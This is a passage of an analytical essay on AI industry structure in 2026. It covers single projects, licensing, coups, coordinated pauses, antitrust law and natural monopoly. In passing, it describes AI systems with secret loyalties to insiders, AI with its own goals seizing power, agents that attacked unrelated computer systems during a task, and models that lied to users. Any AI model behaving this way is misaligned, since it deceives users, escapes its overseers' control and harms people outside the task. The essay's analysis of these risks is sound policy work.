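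One author replied that a single good project might save the rest. It could find an alignment method that others copy, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, which would make every developer and regulator take the danger more seriously. The author considered five projects, two of which have solved alignment, safer than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

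That comparison depends on who wins a conflict between safe and unsafe AI. In the world with five projects, three have not solved alignment. If one unsafe system is enough for a catastrophe, that world is close to certain to have one, and the single project's 40% chance of success is better. If one safe developer can protect everyone, the five-project world is safe, and merging would add a 60% chance of failure. The author expects that good projects can protect the rest for the next few years, but thinks this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

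Another objection is that a group of companies is only as secure as its weakest member. The commenter who raised the urn argument gave a made-up example in which a thief has a 50% chance of stealing a single project's models. With three projects, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance against each falls to 33%, but the chance of at least one theft rises to 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To match the single project's security, each of the three would have to limit its chance of theft to about 21%. This calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and that each theft would do equal harm. One author replied that security only has to be good enough, and guessed that the government could provide very strong protection to between two and five projects.

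Some readers thought the essay undervalued delay. Davidson and Hadshar list bureaucracy as one reason merging might not increase the lead over China. One commenter expected centralising to slow AI development enormously and called this the most important consideration, because it would give safety researchers more time. Others added that one project is easier to persuade to pause than several, and that it could stop to investigate a warning sign without worrying about a domestic rival. One author called the position reasonable but did not favour delay caused by doing everything less competently, since good safety work also takes competence.

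The more likely AI takeover is, the less weight the concentration of human power should have. A commenter pointed out that if AI takes over, it hardly matters how many companies shared control beforehand. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many safety researchers do. They replied that even someone who thinks takeover likely should hesitate to centralise, because it could intensify the race with China.

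The comments also contain a proposal that combines the two remedies. A single project would do pre-training, safety testing and little else, and would be strictly banned from selling products. More than five private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. Only one western organisation would build more capable models, so no domestic race would remain. The project could not use those models to make monopoly profits or buy political influence. This is structural separation applied to a monopoly. The proposal's weakness is that the project would still have the strongest models before anyone else.

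### Licences and tests before release

Davidson and Hadshar suggest another arrangement, in which several companies remain but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* supported independent audits before release and said that developers might at some point need a review before they start training.

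In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made a more detailed proposal, modelled on how the American government regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

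Critics call this regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes rules to protect itself from competition. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, made the charge again in August 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks accused Amodei of using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would drive out start-ups and open-weight models. The DMV is the American office that licenses drivers and is known for long queues. Sacks predicted that models would face similar queues for approval, and that the rules would be a handicap against China, which would not adopt them. He said that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side considered it "too powerful to centralize".

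In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller argues that only wealthy companies could pay for independent tests, and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme. In his view, developers of open-weight models would leave the market, and their users would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. He compares this to letting the makers of patented drugs write the approval rules for cheap generic copies.

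Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. According to Kahn, Amodei pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing. He said he wanted rules that allow open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

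The ten-person start-up in Miller's example would usually fall below the thresholds, because companies that small rarely train frontier models. The thresholds are less help to a company trying to become the fourth or fifth frontier developer, which would cross them with less revenue than the leaders. A company that can pay for frontier training can probably pay for the tests, so delay and uncertainty about the result would be bigger obstacles. Open-weight developers would have a harder time, because users can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it and testers would have to judge the model without them.

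The exemptions also carry a safety risk because they work only while dangerous models are expensive to train. If training becomes cheap enough for a small company to build a model that helps people make biological weapons, the government would have to lower the threshold and regulate small companies too, or accept that risk.

Kahn sides with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He concedes that large chains find the rules easier to follow, but says the public is better off with food safety laws. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is of little use for judging an industry with three leading companies, where losing one would matter far more than losing a restaurant.

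The charge of regulatory capture is an objection only for people who want more companies to enter. Dziuda's racing model has a critical number of developers, and she wants to limit the number of competitors, so a licence that kept some out would serve her aim. Amodei does not defend his proposal that way. If it works as he describes, it would improve each company's safety without reducing the number of developers.

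### Government review in 2026

American developers already face something close to a licence. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

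So far the government has mostly held back the leading developers, which helps the companies trailing them. A 30-day hold on the leader's release would cut its 93-day public lead over the strongest open-weight model by about a third, if the open-weight developer released its own model without waiting.

Review could be a serious obstacle for a newcomer that reaches the frontier. Anthropic could keep selling older models while two others were off the market, but a new company might be counting on a single model to repay its training costs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the government was withholding details of the framework. This secrecy would make it harder for a newcomer to prepare, and it favours companies that already deal with the officials involved. However, the known cases involve Anthropic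 and OpenAI, so there is no example yet of review keeping a newcomer out.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The three routes concentrate power differently. When one developer yields to another, it strengthens that company. A single project combines a company's technology with a government's authority, and licensing gives officials power over every developer.

Concentrated power does not by itself lead to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offer such an explanation in *AI-enabled coups* (2025).

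*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that seizing power takes many people. It notes that even dictators rely on others today, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Those people can refuse orders, resign or warn the public. AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack could do much of their work, so a coup leader would need far fewer willing helpers.

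Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen. In the simplest, the head of an AI project or a government replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Amodei similarly worries that a fully automated army of drones might carry out an unlawful order that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

An insider could also make the loyalty secret by training a system that appears to respect the law while serving a small group. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which they explain that this could spread widely, because a developer could derive a whole AI workforce from a few compromised systems. They think the greatest risk here comes from leaders inside AI projects, especially those who have already replaced their employees with loyal AI.

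Finally, a few senior officials in a company or government could keep the strongest AI capabilities to themselves. They could use them to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade the public and break into computers, building up their power until they could stage a coup. Forethought names project leaders, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and thinks a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

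A coup by people could also end in a takeover by AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters would have removed the main obstacles to the systems taking power themselves. People who worry mostly about losing control of AI therefore have reason to worry about power concentration too.

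### Rival developers as a check

Several developers of similar strength would make each of these steps harder. Experts at a rival company could examine a suspicious system and might recognise a hidden loyalty. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose customers to one that sold a comparable model, so competition gives other people access to advanced capabilities. And a government could buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, so that one corrupt supplier could not control all of them. A single project would weaken all these checks. It could sell a weaker model at a high price and use its strongest one to entrench itself.

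The checks depend on the developers staying close together, which may not last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why a small lead can grow even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose two developers are three months apart on the same curve. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% ahead. But suppose the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that capability is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of months until the curve would reach infinity. When the leader has m months left, the follower has m + 3, so the leader is ahead by a factor of (m + 3)/m. That factor is 1.25 with 12 months left, 2 with three months left and 4 with one month left. Real growth would run into limits before the curve reached infinity, but the developers could stop being comparable when the checks mattered most.

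To prevent this, Davidson and Hadshar would put duties on the leader. It might have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. These duties resemble the public-utility rules that antimonopoly scholars want, but Davidson and Hadshar propose them because they fear coups.

Competition can also weaken safeguards inside each company, because, as Davidson and Hadshar note, a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the internal checks that would reveal a secret loyalty. Rival developers are a weaker check on a head of state, who may be able to pressure all of them at once. A licensing system adds to that pressure, so the limits on political favouritism in Amodei's proposal matter as much as the tests.

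### Theft and misuse

Supporters of consolidation can reply that every extra developer is another place from which a dangerous model could be stolen or accidentally leaked. Each developer also chooses its own customers and safeguards, so someone planning a biological attack needs only one of them to make a mistake. A commenter on the Forethought essay said that nobody would want many independent owners of other weapons of mass destruction.

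One author agreed about such weapons, but proposed using regulation and security to restrict the dangerous capabilities rather than the number of companies. That would work if developers can separate the ability to design a pathogen from the ability to do useful biology, and if all of them do. It would be much harder with open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall.

In the same exchange, one author moved part of the way towards consolidation. A commenter argued in 2025 that companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and that customers kept using them because they were capable. The author agreed that this was evidence against a race to the top, and said that other conversations had also made them more worried about racing. They still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

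## Slowing down by agreement, and the antitrust dispute of 2026

Frontier developers could stop racing without merging if they agreed on a pace and kept to it. No small group would then gain the power that the leaders of a single project would have. The approach also does well in Gan's model, where three developers that follow a common rule face less danger than two that race.

Antitrust lawyers regard an agreement among rivals to hold back as a cartel, the worst offence in their field. Antimonopoly writers had also warned for years that a few AI companies had too much power. In September 2026, leaders of four of those companies publicly backed the idea of slowing down together, and within a week some of their customers had sued them.

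### From an open letter to a three-step plan

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to a collective-action problem, since no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

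Amodei also thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively. Researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

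By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had written in an essay on recursive self-improvement that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Recursive self-improvement is the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic's conditions, which Felstead summarises, were demanding. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges.

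In July, staff of the leading companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. According to coverage listed by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Bloomberg counted more than 1,100 signatories, and The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Days earlier, nearly every big technology company had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI.

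Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

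His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

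Companies would keep training models under this plan, but they would spend enough time on each one to make it safe. The outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

The second step raises antitrust problems. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Huamani reports that he wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to attend, but they would need to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

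Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all replied favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to work together some weeks earlier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) sets out this sequence, which soon became evidence.

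### How the law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate it. Because almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade a little, courts ask whether a restraint is unreasonable, and they have two ways of deciding.

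Judges assess most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Suppose two developers build a joint test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. They share the cost, and customers get results they can compare. A judge would weigh these benefits against the risk that the developers learn each other's release dates.

A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification, because judges have learned from long experience that they almost always hurt buyers. Price fixing is the best-known example, and limiting output is another. If oil producers agree to pump less, the price rises just as it would if they had agreed to raise it.

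A coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, because rivals agree to stop developing and releasing products and customers pay the same subscription for an older model. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn such limits automatically because they are so likely to harm competition.

The same case helps the AI companies a little. It concerned limits on televised college football, and the Court did not apply the automatic rule, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things. The Court weighed the evidence instead, and still struck the limits down. AI companies would have to persuade a judge that their industry also needs some agreement between rivals to work.

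If they succeeded, they would still have to contend with the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An association of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and that judges could not reopen the question for one profession.

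That ruling is a problem for anyone who wants to slow down because racing is dangerous, since in the racing models the danger comes from competition itself. A company that argues this in court is asking for the exception the engineers were denied, and describing the race more convincingly does not help. Its lawyers would do better with a narrower claim, such as that buyers cannot judge safety for themselves and that a shared standard lets developers compete on safety.

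Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind. Its harms could be catastrophic, and most of the victims would not be the companies' customers. A judge might therefore be more receptive to a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The difference is mostly one of scale, and the 1978 decision makes no exception for very large dangers.

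### Why a pause that works is legally dangerous

The most detailed plan for a pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their plan, if developer A's newest model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, A stops work on it and notifies developers B and C, which then stop developing similar models. The developers investigate the capability, find ways to reduce it, and resume work once the models meet safety thresholds defined in advance.

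Alaga and Schuett describe several ways to organise this, and the legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure holds it to its word. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in that, since the developers have made no agreement. This version also offers little safety, because A and C know that B gains most by carrying on while they wait.

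In another version, all three sign a formal contract to pause. This is much riskier because B and C are promising to withhold products that have not failed any test. A court could treat this as a plain agreement between competitors to limit output and condemn it automatically.

Instead of contracting with each other, the developers could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend but still legally risky, because one developer's failed test could keep another's product off the market. Courts have sometimes treated separate contracts as one conspiracy when each company signed on the understanding that its rivals would too. A developer would be unlikely to accept the auditor's orders without that understanding.

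The features that would make a pause effective would also help plaintiffs prove an antitrust case against it. A pause needs a firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating. Plaintiffs in ordinary cartel cases struggle to show that an agreement existed because the members hide it, but here they could read its terms, trigger and enforcement clause. The outside evaluators in Amodei's first step would leave a further record of who had slowed down and when.

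Antitrust damages could be large even if the harm to each customer is small. If a six-month pause made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less each month to ten million subscribers, they would lose $120 million. Federal law trebles antitrust damages, which would bring the total to $360 million, and any one member of the conspiracy can be held liable for the full sum. Felstead adds the cost of years in court, follow-on class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even when federal officials choose not to. A cautious company lawyer might advise against a pause even if it would probably survive a trial.

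### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that these competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

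The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan explains, they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the favourable reply as the acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. They also trace the scheme back to the July staff statement.

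The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. They don't need to, because sincerity is no defence to an automatic violation, and the engineers in the 1978 case may have been sincere too. They also do not object if a company slows down by its own choice. Huamani quotes their complaint that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. This concession does little to weaken their case, because American law generally protects rivals that lobby the government together.

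Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if the most powerful technology companies control safety through private agreements. He and Amodei have similar fears about catastrophe but disagree about whether those companies can be trusted to act on them together.

Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work is the plaintiffs' best fact, and Altman's remark about not waiting makes it look worse for the companies. The plaintiffs' case is probably weakest on what the companies agreed to. A chief executive who says that everyone should slow down has not promised any particular speed, and companies can discuss coordination for weeks without reaching a deal. To win damages, subscribers would also have to show that their service improved more slowly than it would have otherwise, which is hard to measure when companies keep their strongest models private.

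One phrase in Amodei's essay may help the plaintiffs. He promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that if developers acted together, none would lose ground by being careful, but a plaintiff's lawyer could read it as a promise that none would have to fear losing customers to a faster rival.

The court is unlikely to settle any of this soon, because companies in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint, and that decision alone can take months.

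### The exemption bills

Members of Congress began working on an exemption before the July statement. On 18 June Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered one in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). On 23 July Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

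The Senate bill would protect companies that share information or help each other against defined AI security risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those risks. The risks include theft by foreign adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of the ability to monitor or shut down a system. AI that improves itself also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of these.

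Under the bill, companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice before beginning a joint delay, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose.

| | House amendment, June | Senate bill, July |
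|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about delays | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate a strategy | Coordinate or enter into agreements |
| Who receives notice | Attorney General and Federal Trade Commission | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| How the government can defeat the exemption | Determine that the companies lack good faith or are unreasonably harming competition | Show that the delay would probably increase AI security risks overall |

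The companies would also lose the Senate bill's protection if they failed to prove their good faith and purpose. Even so, the July text gives competition officials less control. It leaves out the Federal Trade Commission, and it lets the Attorney General challenge a properly motivated pause only on the grounds that it makes AI more dangerous. That test makes sense to someone who worries mainly about racing, because a pause that let a reckless foreign developer take the lead would fail it. An antimonopoly lawyer would notice that the test no longer covers harm to customers.

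The bill has other gaps. Companies have to give notice, but they do not have to wait for approval or submit to an independent auditor. The bill sets no time limit on a delay and keeps the notices secret, so customers might never learn why a product was late. Its list of conduct that is still prohibited, such as price fixing, market division and boycotts, applies only to the part about sharing information. For joint delays, the public would rely on the tests of good faith and purpose.

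The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against China. The press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes Chinese efforts to copy American models using tens of thousands of fake accounts. It mentions sharing threat information and coordinating "defensive measures", but not agreements to delay. It also says that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing and boycotts, but does not mention that the list of prohibited conduct omits delays.

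The bill had supporters in both camps. Google backed it, as did two AI safety advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division who now works on competition policy at the think tank American Compass, also supported it. She accepted that sharing information between rivals can harm competition but thought the bill was well designed to limit that danger.

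According to the Congressional Record, Schiff and Banks also submitted an amendment to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so senators often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass alone. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. When the Buist plaintiffs sued the next day, they could still point out that Congress had enacted no exemption.

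Even a finished law of this kind would leave companies open to the lawsuits that Felstead's cautious lawyer fears. The exemption would improve their chances of winning, but it is an affirmative defence, which means that a company raises it after being sued and must then prove that it applies.

### Suspicion from Washington and from antimonopoly writers

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave the first public sign of the administration's view on 15 September, when he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while they lobby for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He did not name Anthropic, stressed that this was his personal opinion and noted that President Trump sets federal AI policy. The administration later went further, according to Law360's *Trump Admin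 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors from reaching a company's customers.

Whether a pause protects the leading companies from competition depends on who has to slow down. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leading closed one. If only the closed leaders paused for that long, it could roughly catch up with their public models. But if the leaders also obtained rules that bound everybody, their followers would have to slow down too and the gap would remain. Ferguson's suspicion of companies that ask for both a pause and rules therefore has some basis, although it would not apply to a rule that bound only the leaders.

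In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), the antimonopoly writers Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute dismissed the companies' appeal for an exemption as a ruse. But they also offered a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Despite their strong language, this puts them fairly close to Felstead, who also wants talks to go ahead under conditions that the companies do not write for themselves.

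Karpf asked who should be setting the pace, pointing out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow, had just made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), added that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Anthropic went public two months later.

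He also objected to the first step of Amodei's plan. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR cannot fine anyone, and a company that invites evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave.

Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar argument in a television interview on 4 October, after AI leaders signed a "constitution" to police themselves (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said, and called on Congress to help regulate AI.

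Supporters of an agreement can fairly answer that nobody in Washington was setting a pace and that only the companies could start. It is also harder to accuse the 1,100 staff who signed the July statement of self-interest than to accuse a chief executive who is preparing to sell shares, though many of those staff probably own shares too.

### Exemption, guidance or a legal duty

Felstead wants narrow, conditional protection. He opposes giving AI companies "a general dispensation from antitrust law" because he thinks the industry has real concentration problems and enforcers are right to distrust agreements between competitors. His earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), is mostly about less drastic cooperation, such as testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources. Fear of antitrust suits may discourage even these forms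 of cooperation.

In a March 2026 article for Lawfare, he suggested two routes. Congress could create safe harbours for safety work, perhaps copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Or the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

The agencies had already opened the way for the second route. They had withdrawn their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, and on 23 February 2026 they asked the public whether to replace them. In a comment published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission called the inquiry "timely and welcome". Several other submissions asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI laboratories.

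Business lawyers were still discussing in November whether a joint slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, took up the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November. One answer put to contributors was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can already recognise cooperation that is genuine and narrowly tailored. The Chamber framed the debate as a choice between relying on existing law and asking the agencies for clearer guidance, neither of which would require an act of Congress.

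Guidance is quicker to write than a statute, and it would work well for joint testing and information sharing. It would do much less for a pause, because federal agencies can promise not to sue but cannot bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or judges. The Buist plaintiffs are private citizens, so a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped them from filing.

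Congress could instead order developers to stop when a model crosses a stated capability threshold. Felstead argues that such a law would largely remove the antitrust difficulty, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. He calls it the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

People who agree on little else could accept some version of it. The Buist plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation. Khan wants Congress to act, and Karpf wants rules backed by penalties. Amodei has also moved in this direction. In September, his second step was for the companies to coordinate with each other, with government support. In November, he described the same step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and he outlined legislation with five parts: a duty to assess risks, tests and audits, outside evaluators working inside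 each company, speed limits that would keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a measured pace for the frontier as a whole.

That outline partly answers Karpf's complaint about evaluators, because a statute could make their access compulsory. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, so he would want a limit on speed, whereas in Felstead's example developers stop at a threshold. Sacks and others who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture would oppose either approach, and so might anyone who thinks slowing American companies helps China.

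Congress had made little progress by the autumn. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that the talks had stalled and that senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the November election.

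To protect developers from Section 1, any such law would have to compel them to slow down. A developer that stops because the law orders it to has made no agreement with its rivals, so Section 1 does not apply. A statute that merely encouraged developers to agree on a pace would leave them exposed, because they would still be making the agreement themselves. Companies that privately agreed to go slower than the statute required would be exposed for the same reason.

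## Why antimonopoly scholars see concentration as the danger

The *Buist* subscribers object to an agreement between AI companies. Antimonopoly scholars have a wider complaint, which would apply even if the companies had no agreement. They think a few firms control what everyone else needs to build or use AI, and that this control does harm even when nobody breaks the law.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the lower layers of the AI stack are already concentrated among a few sellers and that high costs will keep them that way. They expect this oligopoly to harm the economy, national security, equality and democracy if governments leave it unregulated. They say that AI poses other problems too, and they don't rank these harms against those.

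### Concentration in chips and cloud computing

One company dominates at each of several successive steps in the chip industry. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. Narechania and Sitaraman cite estimates that TSMC had 58.5% of the chip-manufacturing market in 2022, against 15.8% for Samsung, and that Nvidia sold between 80% and 95% of the graphics processors used for AI.

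A company in that position can decide who gets scarce goods. TSMC put Apple's orders ahead of other customers' during a shortage, and Nvidia reportedly prefers not to send large shipments to companies trying to compete with it.

Cloud computing is concentrated partly because data centres are expensive and partly because customers find it hard to switch providers. A customer that switches may have to change its software, hire new developers and pay a fee to take its data out. Some businesses said even a 20% discount would not persuade them to move. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the top 50 public software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own data centres, but such companies tend to stay with their cloud providers.

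The cloud market has so far stayed concentrated, as predicted, since the combined share of the three largest providers has barely changed in the past year.

### The argument that AI is a natural monopoly

Newcomers could still break up a concentrated market if entry were cheap. Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, gave two reasons to doubt that it would be. One is that training a model is expensive but answering a question with it is cheap. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as the number of questions grows, which can create a natural monopoly.

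Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent. If customers ask 100 billion questions a year, the answers cost another $1 billion. One company can serve everybody for $2 billion, or two cents a question. Two companies that each train a model and split the questions spend $3 billion in total, or three cents a question.

Narechania's other reason is data. The first application on the market learns from its customers' questions before any competitor has customers. Its answers improve, which attracts more customers and brings in more data.

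Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, reached a similar conclusion about the most capable models but put more weight on cost and thought the data loop was minor by comparison. They added that one model can do many kinds of work, such as planning a holiday and checking computer code, that skilled engineers are scarce, and that companies increasingly keep their methods secret. They expected a few companies to lead, with intense competition behind them.

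Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training matters less than how it compares with the size of the market. In the example above, if customers ask a trillion questions a year, one company spends $11 billion and two together spend $12 billion. The second model adds only 9% to the total cost, which customers might gladly pay for a choice of products. Goldstein and Salib put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion.

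They also point out that a developer can save a great deal of money by entering the market late. Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway whose rivals could lay the same track for half the price eight months later. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on a better model in late 2024, though that figure excludes the research behind the model.

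They respond to the data argument by saying that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Success depends on building good practice problems, so a company with more users has little advantage. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) also concludes that regulators have overstated the danger of a monopoly built on data.

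### What late 2026 shows about natural monopoly

The market has not become a monopoly. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models. The lead has also passed from OpenAI, which Vipra and Korinek called the clear market leader in 2023, to Anthropic.

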